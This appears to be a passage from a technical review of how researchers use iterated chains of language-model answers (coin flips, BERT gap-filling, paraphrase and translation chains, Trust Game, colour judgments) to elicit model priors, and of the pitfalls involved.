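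Studies that compare models with a known correct posterior have mixed results. The most favourable to the chains is Gupta and colleagues' finding that models update on coin flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but from poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) also used coin flips, up to 100 of them, and compared each prediction with that of a Bayesian who starts from a flat prior. The models usually moved in the right direction. Smaller ones stayed too close to 50%, which a strong prior could explain. When the coin came up heads a quarter or three quarters of the time, larger ones often went too far, towards 0% or 100%. Giving the flips too much weight can't explain this, since it would move the prediction no further than the observed proportion. It looks more as if the models name the likelier side when asked what comes next.

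Good predictions don't identify a prior, either. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, showed models up to 49 points from an unknown curve and asked for the value at a new one. With enough points, the models' errors generally came close to those of the ideal Bayesian method for such curves. Akata and colleagues then looked for the prior that made the models' predictions most probable, and found one that gives more weight to rough, jagged curves. But the same test also favoured the jagged prior for a Bayesian program whose actual prior gave more weight to smooth curves, because the jagged prior spreads its predictions more widely. After a correction for this, smoother priors fit better in some cases.

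On a harder task, an unmodified model may not be Bayesian at all. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights after seeing which flights a traveller preferred in earlier rounds. The original Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. Agreement was 84% after training on that assistant's recommendations and 69% after training on the traveller's actual choices instead. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of either trained model, but found little trace of them in the original.

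The chain method needs answers that are close to Bayesian, but how close they must be depends on the prior. Suppose a model samples correctly from its posterior in the coin task, except that its answers are on average one head in 100 too high. A model with an error this small could pass most tests of Bayesian updating. But each round adds the error again, and earlier errors fade only as fast as the influence of the starting point. With 10 flips per round and a Beta(5,5) prior, the final average is 2 heads too high. With Beta(1,1), it is 6 heads too high. With Beta(0.1,0.1), the same arithmetic gives 51, which is enough to push almost every chain to all heads.

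Letting the model reason before it answers would reduce some of these errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models compute the exact posterior when the problem has an exact solution, and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they can run code, they also approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. In the tests with a known correct posterior, however, Filbry and colleagues gave the models the prior. A model that can multiply a stated prior by a likelihood may not have a stable prior of its own about cakes or lifespans. Working through the probabilities first may also make a model's answers fit together better, but those answers may reflect assumptions it settles on while reasoning instead of the ones behind the quick replies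 that Zhu and Griffiths wanted.

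## Chains that pass sentences and texts

A lifespan chain discards most of the information in each answer, because the next prompt contains only a random age up to that answer. A chain that passes on whole sentences needs another way to remove information, or the model could copy the first sentence forever. In the telephone game, mishearing removes it. Meylan and colleagues ran a web version in which each participant repeated a spoken sentence for the next, so the sentences should drift towards what listeners expect to hear. Language models that represent the preceding context abstractly, for instance as phrases, best predicted the participants' changes.

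### Filling in one word at a time

Yamakoshi and colleagues removed information from BERT's sentences by erasing words. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, so it can't simply write a sentence from left to right. The chain instead produces whole sentences in three steps.

1. A program picks one position in the sentence at random and hides the word there.
2. BERT assigns a probability to every word that could fill the gap.
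3. The program draws a word in proportion to these probabilities, and the completed sentence goes back to the first step.

In one example, "food was running short, and winters were colder" changes to "time was running short" and then to "time was running out".

This procedure fits the theory of iterated learning quite well. The full sentence is the hypothesis, and the sentence with a gap is the data. The experimenter knows the likelihood exactly, because the program hides each position with equal probability. The program also draws each reply at random from BERT's probabilities, so the replies are known to be samples. The weak point is that BERT's predictions for different gaps may not be compatible with any single distribution over sentences.

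As with the cats' features, the result can then depend on the order of redrawing. Picking positions at random means the experimenter doesn't have to choose an order. Yamakoshi and colleagues cite a theorem by Bengio and colleagues that the random version has a unique stationary distribution, which approaches the distribution behind the training text as the model's predictions approach the correct ones. The theorem doesn't remove the conflicts among BERT's imperfect predictions.

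A chain that changes one word at a time also gets stuck easily. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", BERT will usually restore whichever of the three words the program hides. Some chains produced the same sentence for 5,000 epochs in a row, where an epoch is about one redraw per position. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave each chain a probability of 0.001 per epoch of blanking the whole sentence and starting again, which frees a stuck chain after 1,000 epochs on average. However, sentences drawn soon after a restart don't yet follow the stationary distribution. If recovery took 64 epochs (a rough estimate from n log n for a sentence of 21 tokens), about 6% of the sentences would fall in that period.

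To check convergence, the experimenters started ten chains from each of 20 Wikipedia sentences. BERT assigned high probability to half of these sentences and low probability to the other half, and the chains from the two groups soon began to mix. To be safe, they still discarded the first 1,000 epochs of each chain as burn-in. They kept one sentence every 500 epochs after that so that the samples would be nearly independent.

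They compared 5,000 of these sentences, each 11 tokens long, with sentences of the same length from BERT's training text, which consists of Wikipedia and a collection of books. Words had similar frequency ranks in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. The chain produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions, and its sentences had a slightly simpler structure. Some sentences contained made-up, scientific-sounding words such as "neopomphorus".

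A second sampler, which used the Metropolis-Hastings method, did worse. It proposes the same one-word changes, but accepts or rejects each one based on a score for the whole sentence that adds up how well each word fits the rest. The word ranks in its output had a correlation of only 0.48 with those in the training text. Many of the highest-scoring sentences were repetitive, because each copy of a repeated phrase or name makes the other copies easy to predict.

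Yamakoshi and colleagues then recruited 1,016 people to rate 4,040 sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Their regression implies these average ratings:

| Source | Short (about 11 tokens) | Medium (21) | Long (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| BERT, random positions | 67 | 57 | 53 |
| BERT, Metropolis-Hastings | 53 | 35 | 26 |

Two simpler language models trained on Wikipedia scored about 40 and 14 on short sentences. The BERT chain's failures often make sense phrase by phrase but not as a whole, as in "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Longer sentences leave more room for such mistakes.

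Both samplers use the same gap-filling probabilities from the same BERT, but they settle on different distributions, and one could call either of them BERT's prior. The argument for the random-position chain is that its sentences are closer to the training text. The training text provides an outside standard, which the GPT-4 chains lacked, but comparing sentences with it tests BERT and the sampler together. If BERT assigns too much probability to nouns, a faithful sampler should produce too many of them. The surplus could also come from conflicts among BERT's predictions, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

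The number of tokens in a chain never changes, so the result describes only sentences of that length. Yamakoshi and colleagues point out that a chain is unnecessary for models that write from left to right, such as GPT-2, because one can sample text by running the model forward. Chat models also write from left to right, but they normally respond to an instruction. Most text chains with chat models therefore give the model a task, such as rephrasing, and the task helps determine where the chain ends up.

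### Rephrasing the same sentence

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models repeatedly rephrase the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles while preserving their meaning. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini. Each call included only the latest version of the sentence, and the main chains ran for 50 rounds. One set of chains always used the most probable token, and another sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

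Without sampling, most chains soon settled on a single sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue", while Llama alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

With sampling, Qwen kept alternating between "begin" and "start" for all 50 rounds. Llama's version of the same sentence grew from five words to 36, with the prologue now offering "essential background information" and "laying a solid foundation" for later events. Llama added these claims despite instructions to preserve the meaning.

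A longer test with GPT-4o mini suggests that many sampled chains settle very slowly, if at all. After 500 rounds, the average chain had produced between 104 and 163 different sentences, depending on the type of text. Between 66% and 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Geng and colleagues estimated a stationary distribution from the first half of each chain and used it to predict the second half. The estimate did worse than assuming that each sentence would be as common as in the first half, and they conclude that the chains hadn't reached a stationary regime.

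Counting exact sentences may make the chains look less settled than they are, since a moved comma counts as a new sentence. By contrast, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studies drafts that a model repeatedly improves, and reports that they quickly converge to a region of similar texts, within which small edits continue. Whether a text chain has converged therefore depends partly on how much two texts must differ for the experimenter to count them as different.

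Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, measured alternation without requiring exact repeats. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the input for the next round. They based their score on how many character edits it takes to turn each text into the one from two rounds earlier, as a share of its length. A score of 1 means the two are always identical. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

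These scores mean little without knowing how much a single paraphrase changes a text. In a test on whole paragraphs, GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 when prompted to use more varied grammar. Texts two rounds apart therefore differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so the model was making large changes and then undoing about half of them.

The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four prompts, rotated through four models or raised the temperature, until the text became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Passing on a random candidate instead of the most probable one also weakened the cycle, so part of the effect comes from the experimenters' selection rule.

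### Translating and retelling

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested round-trip translation by having Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate 450 English documents into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how many of the original facts survived. Chains through French kept the most facts, and chains through Thai usually kept the fewest. One of Llama's Thai chains began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car. By round 10, a bus was fined instead of the driver. By round 100, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion and a collision with a rock.

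Llama's weaker Thai probably explains much of this final story, since the same model and documents gave much less distorted results through French, so the story may not show what Llama expects news to be like. At temperatures near zero, chains through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, whereas at 1.0 they kept losing facts. More restrictive prompts also preserved more of the original.

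Geng and colleagues give a simpler example of how the second language affects the chain. GPT-4o mini repeatedly translated a sentence about Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter into French and back. The English alternated irregularly between "a mix of emotions" and "a mixture of emotions", because both became "un mélange" in French. The model therefore had to choose between the two words each time it translated back into English, much as BERT fills in a hidden word. Most of the sentence, however, stayed the same in every round.

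Retelling can allow much more change. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 texts written by people. In separate tasks, six models rephrased the text, wrote a new one inspired by it, or continued it. For each task, each model ran 100 chains of 50 rounds, with five chains starting from each text. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty.

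For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 rounds from the value in the original text:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s measures how much of the original differences remains. If s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly applying the line converges to I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. With a strength of 1, the starting text has no effect on the average result.

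Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity fell quickly towards zero, and its attractors were stronger than those of the other properties. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest. Models tuned to follow instructions ended with texts that were shorter but harder to read than those of the base models.

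A slope below 1 is a weak requirement, however, and the line describes only averages. The distribution of positivity in Llama3's texts had two peaks. If half the chains ended with very positive texts and half with very negative ones, the line could put the attractor at neutral, where few chains ended. Perez and colleagues did check their method by using the first 10 rounds to predict the results after 50, and judged by eye that it worked.

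### Whether the endpoint is a prior

Researchers disagree about what to call these endpoints. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), whose chains retrain the model in each round, suggests that one can interpret the final state as the model's implicit "prior" over natural language. Perez and colleagues instead use the term "attractor", which they define as the fixed point of a repeated process, to avoid assuming that models have priors in the way people do.

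The instruction is one reason for caution, because it can itself push the text in a particular direction. Suppose a meaning can be worded in only three ways, A, B and C, which a model would use 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When told to rephrase a text, the model samples from these probabilities but never repeats the wording it was given.

| Wording | Model's preference | Chain that samples a different wording | Chain that picks the best different wording |
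|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |

If p is the model's preference for a wording, that wording's share of the sampling chain settles at a value proportional to p × (1 − p). No wording can have a share above half, however strongly the model prefers it, because the chain must move to a different wording in the next round. The chain therefore underestimates a strong preference even when the model samples perfectly.

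A chain that always picks the best wording other than the current one alternates between two wordings, A and B. If the prompt also rules out the wording before the current one, the chain rotates through A, B and C. Wang and colleagues saw this in practice when they also showed models the previous paraphrase and required the next text to differ from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step one, so the instruction determined the cycle's length.

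Alternation also conflicts with the Bayesian account. A chain of Bayesian samplers that starts at a given answer is at least as likely to be at that answer after one round as after two. For the agent that believed in lifespans of 60, 80 and 100, 32% of the chains that start at 60 are at 60 after one round and 26% after two. The transition matrix of such a chain has no negative eigenvalues, and regular alternation requires one. Qwen's chain about the prologue never gave the same sentence twice in a row and always returned to it two rounds later, which a posterior sampler would not do under any choice of prior and likelihood.

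A cycle can also make chains appear to have converged. If all chains start from the same sentence and alternate in step between two sentences, rounds 10 and 12 look identical, although round 11 is different. Averaging over many rounds hides the alternation and gives each sentence a stable share of 50%.

Another obstacle is that rephrasing has no specified noise process. In the coin chain, ten flips leave uncertainty about the coin, which the prior helps to resolve. A complete sentence leaves very little uncertainty about its meaning, so even an ideal Bayesian reader who passed on the inferred meaning in new words would change it very slowly. A model that obeyed an instruction to preserve the meaning would never change it, so the endpoint would always depend on the starting text.

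One could still ask for a separate distribution over the wordings of each meaning. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) shows mathematically what this requires by analysing a rewriting process that stays within one class of content, has a stated target distribution and rejects some attempted rewrites. The process has no negative eigenvalues, and the influence of the first text fades exponentially. An ordinary chain of "rephrase this" prompts lacks these guarantees because they come from the design of the process.

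The retelling results partly fit the Bayesian account. Under that account, the starting text should lose influence faster when each round carries over less of the old text, and looser tasks did produce stronger attraction. But the amount of evidence shouldn't change the endpoint, and Perez and colleagues found more positive endpoints for continuing and taking inspiration than for rephrasing. This comparison isn't decisive because weak attractors are hard to locate. With a slope of 0.9, an error of 0.02 in the intercept I moves the estimated position by 0.2. A model may also have different expectations about continuations and paraphrases, in which case the tasks wouldn't share a single prior over texts.

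Less demanding instructions don't avoid the problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes telephone-game chains with GPT-3.5 in which one version of the prompt omits any demand for accuracy and only asks the model to relay the message, with the stated aim of observing its intrinsic bias in passing on information. But a model may interpret "relay the message" as an instruction to copy. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the influence of instructions explicit by comparing two prompts. One asks for a slightly more fluent sentence each time and is expected to lead to a stable text. The other asks the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea, which should keep the meaning changing. If a chain with the first prompt ends in fluent prose, the request for fluency is enough to explain it.

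*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes that the rule for building the next prompt can itself create repeatable patterns in the sequence of texts, and that once a text falls into a repetitive template, it may stay there. Such a template could be poor evidence of the model's prior.

A partial check is to test for detailed balance, which means that a settled chain moves from any text to any other as often as it moves back, as the lifespan chains did between 60 and 80. Every chain of Bayesian samplers has this property. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) tested an agent searching for formulas and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sides of the detailed balance equation, which should be equal. This suggests that a stable set of preferences can govern a model's repeated steps. But those preferences needn't be a prior, since the chain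 that samples a different wording also has detailed balance and still gets the shares wrong.

A text chain would match the theorem's assumptions more closely if its noise came from a known source. A program could delete each word with a fixed probability and ask a chat model to restore the original, as BERT does for one word at a time. The experimenter would then know the likelihood, and the model would be asked to make the inference that the theorem assumes. If the model samples from a posterior, chains that delete 20% of the words should reach the same final distribution as chains that delete 50%, but more slowly.

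## Whether the prior stays the same across prompts and models

Even a chain that meets every premise of the theorem recovers a prior for one particular prompt. A model that expects men to live to about 80 may expect less of men in ancient Egypt, and every prompt contains some description of this kind. If c stands for everything in the prompt except the evidence, the model's posterior is

p(h | d, c) ∝ p(d | h, c) × p(h | c)

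and the chain can recover only p(h | c), the prior given that description.

### Which changes should move a prior

A prior is stable if it changes only when the meaning of c changes. Replacing "a random man" with "a man picked at random", reordering the sentences, or having the model reply in digits instead of words shouldn't affect it. The number of observations shouldn't either, because it belongs to d. But if the prompt adds that the man lives in Japan, where men live longer than average, the prior should change.

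Role prompts are harder to classify. "Imagine that you are a participant in a psychology experiment" may only set the scene, or it may be a request to answer with someone else's prior. A model that follows such a request will answer differently, and the chain may recover that prior correctly, but it won't be the prior the model uses when a user asks a plain question.

Nobody appears to have published chains that elicit priors using prompts that differ only in synonyms, word order or answer format. The direct evidence comes from chains that vary the story, model or role, and any of these changes could legitimately move the prior.

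### Five stories about causes

In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and Griffiths repeated the task about proteins and genes with four other cover stories. They kept the noisy-OR rule and the starting strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, and studied only causes that produce an effect.

| Story | Cause and effect | Question about the cause | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | A protein turns on a gene | Of 100 inactive genes, how many would turn on? | One number |
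| Pencils | A new form of carbon sets off a detector | Of 100 pencils containing it, how many would set off the detector? | Two numbers |
| Medicine | An allergy drug upsets hormone levels | Of 100 people without the imbalance, how many would develop it? | Two numbers |
| Dogs | Music makes dogs wag their tails | Of 100 dogs not wagging, how many would start? | Two numbers |
| Psychics | A psychic makes molecules emit photons | Of 100 molecules not emitting, how many would start? | Two numbers |

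Zhu and Griffiths visually compared GPT-4's final distributions with the human distributions from Yeung and Griffiths' experiment and judged that they aligned. The 2025 conference version omits this comparison.

GPT-4's agreement with people within each story does not show that its prior is stable across stories, and Zhu and Griffiths do not measure how far the prior moved from one story to another. The psychic story should have moved it a good deal, since anyone who doubts psychic powers should expect a strength near zero. If GPT-4 gave psychics and proteins the same strength, that stability would suggest it was insensitive to the story.

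The answer format also changed along with the story, so a difference between the gene story and the others could come from the format. The gene prompts ask for the background strength and the protein's strength in separate questions, each answered with a single number. The other four ask for both at once and give "(50, 50)" as an example reply, which may pull answers towards the middle. In the joint posterior, a stronger background goes with a weaker protein, because either could explain the same active genes. Asking for the two strengths separately loses this connection unless the second prompt includes the first answer.

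The pencil story's question about the cause asks for the overall detection rate, which includes false alarms. In the other stories, the question starts from cases where the effect is absent, so the answer is the strength w1. If the computer also used the pencil answer as w1, it counted the false alarms again in every round. Suppose the false-alarm rate stays at 30%, w1 starts at 0.3, and the model merely repeats the detection rate it sees. The computer generates detections at a rate of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, the model answers 51, and the next rate is 1 − 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.66. After 12 rounds the rate is 0.99. A model with no prior would seem to expect a very strong cause, much as people did in the gene story.

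### The wording that the prompts share

The lifespan, cake and future-event prompts all begin "You are an expert at predicting future events." The Pharaoh prompt describes GPT-4 as an expert on how long Pharaohs ruled, which may help explain why its answers were more accurate than people's. In the coin task, GPT-4 has to imagine being a participant in an experiment, which could lead it to imitate human answers. Some of the contrast between the coin and lifespan results could therefore come from the difference in role as well as the difference in subject.

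Yan and colleagues reused Zhu and Griffiths' instruction to give a single value quickly. The resulting priors describe a model that answers immediately, and may not apply to the same model when it reasons first.

All three studies also set the temperature to 1, so they can't show how much their results depend on it. In theory, a lower temperature exaggerates a model's preferences. Chains of rephrased text are less predictable. Geng and colleagues found that their diversity can rise or fall depending on the temperature and the first sentence.

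### Lifespans and trust across models

Cui and Yu gave all six of their models the same lifespan prompt. They write that the models "consistently converge to similar distributions", which could mean that each model's results were similar from every starting point, or that results were also similar across models. They show the distributions in figures but don't report a measure of the distance between them.

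If the models do agree on lifespans, that contrasts with the coin task, where the same six models ended anywhere from all tails to all heads. One likely reason is shared knowledge, since life expectancy is well documented and the bias of an unspecified coin is not. But errors also fade faster in the lifespan chain, so models with equally small biases could look alike on lifespans and very different on coins. In the three-lifespan example, consistently answering one year too high raises the final average by only about 1.2 years, whereas a one-head error adds six heads in the coin chain with a flat prior.

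Yan and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing 20 models on the Trust Game. In this game, player A sends some money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and player B decides how much to return. The model reads about five past exchanges, in which player B received $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27, and predicts what fraction player B will return next time. The computer then generates five new exchanges, using the prediction as the probability that player B returns each dollar. Each model ran 270 chains of 30 rounds, with 30 chains starting from each of nine values between 0.1 and 0.9.

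The models ended up with substantially different distributions. GPT-4.1's was the closest to that of human experiments, where people return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast had lower averages, and the distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks. So language models don't share a single prior, even when the prompts are identical.

The widths of these distributions are harder to interpret because Yan and colleagues describe each answer as the posterior mean, not a draw from the posterior. Human return rates have a standard deviation of 0.114. If a model had a Beta prior with the same mean and standard deviation and answered with the posterior mean, its answers would end up with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The model would look more certain than people despite having the same prior. The average isn't affected, so comparing averages is safer.

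Yan and colleagues then changed the prompts for GPT-4.1 to describe player A as a doctor, an AI or a public figure such as Elon Musk or Mahatma Gandhi. The average ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across these descriptions. With 270 chains per description, each average would have a standard error of about 0.007 if the spread were similar to the human one, so chance can't explain a range this wide.

Four invented descriptions of player A made the pattern clearer. The average return was 0.18 when player A was neither warm nor competent, 0.20 when competent but cold, 0.35 when warm but not competent, and 0.45 when both. A formula based on these four cases, combined with GPT-4.1's own ratings of the other characters' warmth and competence, accounted for 81% of the variation in those characters' averages. The prior changes in an orderly way with the description, as one would hope when the meaning of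 the prompt changes. Any account of GPT-4.1's prior about trust therefore has to specify who player A is supposed to be.

These experiments ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and no one appears to have since used chains to elicit priors from models released in 2026. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists recent work with chains of language models, but that work is about text drift, cooperation, invented languages and models trained on their own output. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) obtained priors from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, through ordinary prompts rather than chains.

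### Indirect evidence from single answers

Experiments without chains show how wording, roles and reasoning affect individual answers. They can't show whether a chain's result is stable, but they suggest which changes are worth testing in chains.

The order of questions can change the prior a model states, even though it shouldn't. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people, Claude and GPT-4o stated a prior, a likelihood and a posterior for questions about whether a man was a doctor. People and Claude gave higher priors when the likelihood question came first than when it came last. GPT-4o gave lower ones, so a correction that worked for one model would make the other worse. The effect was largest for Claude and only a few percentage points for GPT-4o.

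Giving the model a role sometimes has very little effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) varied only the role in the prompt, using 16 roles and a neutral one. An unflattering student role lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points, a statistically significant but tiny drop. These questions had correct answers, however, and a role may matter more where the model has to guess. Gupta and colleagues found that coin flips in the prompt outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so evidence may also outweigh a role. Even then, a small effect could build up over many rounds of a chain.

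In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, with a 95% interval for each. They varied the reasoning effort on nine models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 23%. Across the models, more effort did not consistently improve accuracy, but it did widen the intervals, so a chain of high-effort answers might produce a broader prior than a chain of low-effort ones. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether the prior stays the same, because a model's estimates can change without getting any better or worse.

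The same caution applies to comparisons between models. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to state full distributions for similar statistics and found that most had about the same average error. This doesn't show that the models had the same priors, because two models can be equally wrong in opposite directions.

Few studies have tested how instruction tuning affects the prior that a chain elicits. Gu and colleagues found that tuned models choose random digits much less evenly than base models, so the base and tuned versions of a model could give different distributions even if they had learned the same facts.

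### Telling a prompt effect from chance

An experimenter first needs to measure how much the result varies when the prompt and model stay the same. In the three-lifespan example, the prior has a standard deviation of 14 years, so the average of 100 independent chains has a standard error of 1.4 years, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2 years. An experimenter would need about 780 chains per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of 2 years at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 chains per prompt, two histograms could look alike even if the prior had shifted by an amount that matters.

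Each condition also needs more than one wording. To test the effect of adding "in Japan", the experimenter could write ten versions of the prompt and run each with and without those words. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses this kind of pairing, with two prompts that differ in one attribute. The spread of the ten versions' averages shows how much the wording matters, after accounting for chance. If the averages have a standard deviation of 3 years and chance contributes 1.4, the wording contributes about 2.6, because the variances add. The effect of "in Japan" counts as a change in the model's prior for Japanese men only if it is consistent across versions.

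Successive answers in a chain resemble each other, so the analysis should treat the chain as the unit. *The PIMMUR Principles* did this for telephone-game chains run under three sets of instructions. Its statistical model estimated the effects of the instructions and the round while allowing each chain its own average. A study of priors could also give each prompt wording its own average.

For small problems, the experimenter doesn't need to run chains. The coin task has only 11 possible prompts, from 0 to 10 heads. If the experimenter can see the probability the model gives to every reply from 0 to 100, those 11 prompts determine the whole Markov chain, and its stationary distribution can be calculated exactly. Any difference between two wordings is then a real effect of the prompt. If the probabilities are hidden, the experimenter can estimate them by repeating each prompt 100 times. This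 takes 1,100 calls, slightly fewer than 100 chains of 12 rounds. The prompts with all heads or all tails need more repeats, because a rare reply to them can determine where the chain ends.

The final distributions may differ even when the prior is the same, because a new wording could change the likelihood the model uses, for instance by making clear that the computer picked the man's age at random. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how people read facial expressions, raises the same concern about mismatched likelihoods in chains of human answers.

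Shifting every answer by the same amount can also look like a change of prior. In the trust chains, where five exchanges supply $75 worth of evidence, a difference of 0.15 between two prior averages changes each answer by only about 0.03 if the prior is as strong as the human distribution implies. A fixed shift of 0.03 in each answer would produce the same 0.15 difference by the end of the chain. Showing the model a single exchange in which player B received $15 would separate the two explanations. The answers should differ by about 0.08 if the prior has changed, but still by 0.03 if the description only shifts every answer by a fixed amount.

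## Whether chains agree with other ways of eliciting a prior

Nobody can observe GPT-4's true prior over lifespans directly, so the main way to check one method of eliciting it is to compare the result with another method's. The comparison is most useful when the two methods go wrong in different ways. For example, a model asked outright can repeat a textbook figure, while a chain can accumulate small errors over many rounds. If both methods still give the same distribution, the model probably holds a prior close to it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a source of error, such as a model's tendency to round to multiples of five.

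Some disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model states a distribution of lifespans that averages 80 years, but its chain settles at 82.5. Both results can be right if the stated distribution is about men at birth and the model treats the man in each chain prompt as a random living man. A disagreement is more worrying when both measurements are about the same men and the same evidence, as when a model gives 70-year-old men a 30% chance of reaching 90, yet predicts 90 or more in only two of a hundred replies about a 70-year-old man.

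### GPT-4's colours for six objects

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used four methods to elicit the colours GPT-4 associates with chocolate, lemons, strawberries, grass, eggshells and lavender. They represented each colour to GPT-4 only as three numbers, hue (0 to 360), saturation (0 to 100) and lightness (0 to 100). For each object c, they aimed to find p(x | c), GPT-4's probability distribution over colours x.

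- In direct prompting, GPT-4 names the three numbers that best match the object.
- In yes-or-no judgments, the computer picks a colour at random from the whole space and asks GPT-4 whether it matches. The accepted colours form the distribution.
- In pairwise choice, GPT-4 picks the better match from two colours, the current one and a new one, and its choice becomes the current colour.
- In Gibbs sampling, the computer hides one of the three numbers and GPT-4 fills it in, given the other two.

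These methods could give different results simply because their questions are worded differently. A model that answers yes to every plausible red for strawberries will produce a wide distribution, but the same model may always give one typical red when asked to name a color.

Pairwise choice recovers p(x | c) only if GPT-4 chooses with the right probabilities. When the current colour is x and the new one is x′, it must switch with probability

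A(x → x′) = p(x′ | c) / (p(x′ | c) + p(x | c))

This is the Barker acceptance rule, which A. A. Barker published in 1965 in work on simulating plasmas. Under this rule, a colour three times as probable as the alternative is chosen 75% of the time. Once the chain follows p(x | c), the rate of moves from x to x′ is proportional to p(x | c) × p(x′ | c) / (p(x | c) + p(x′ | c)). Swapping x and x′ leaves this rate unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays the same. This requires the computer to be as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′. Zhu and colleagues had it propose a nearby colour in 90% of rounds, typically five or six points away on each scale, and a random colour from the whole space in the other 10%.

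If GPT-4 favours the better option too strongly, the chain exaggerates its preferences. With a prior of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 over lifespans of 60, 80 and 100, a model that squares the odds would choose a lifespan twice as probable as its rival four times out of five. Its chain would settle at 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17 under pairwise choice, whereas the same exaggeration in the ordinary lifespan chain gives 0.22, 0.65 and 0.13. Because these results differ, running both methods would reveal the exaggeration, which neither would reveal alone.

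Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and ran every method for 500 iterations. They ran yes-or-no judgments, pairwise choice and Gibbs sampling four times each, which gave 2,000 samples per object. Gibbs sampling usually settled within ten iterations and pairwise choice took longest, according to a standard check that compares variation within chains with variation between them.

They then compared GPT-4's colours with people's, using data that Harrison and colleagues had published in 2020. People in that experiment adjusted one slider at a time to match a word. To compare the distributions, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 18 × 10 × 10 = 1,800 cells and used a version of the Hellinger distance:

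H² = 1 − Σ √(p_i × q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of human and GPT-4 colours in cell i. The distance is 0 if the shares are equal in every cell, and 1 if the two sets have no cell in common.

| Object | Direct prompting | Yes-or-no judgments | Pairwise choice | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
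| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

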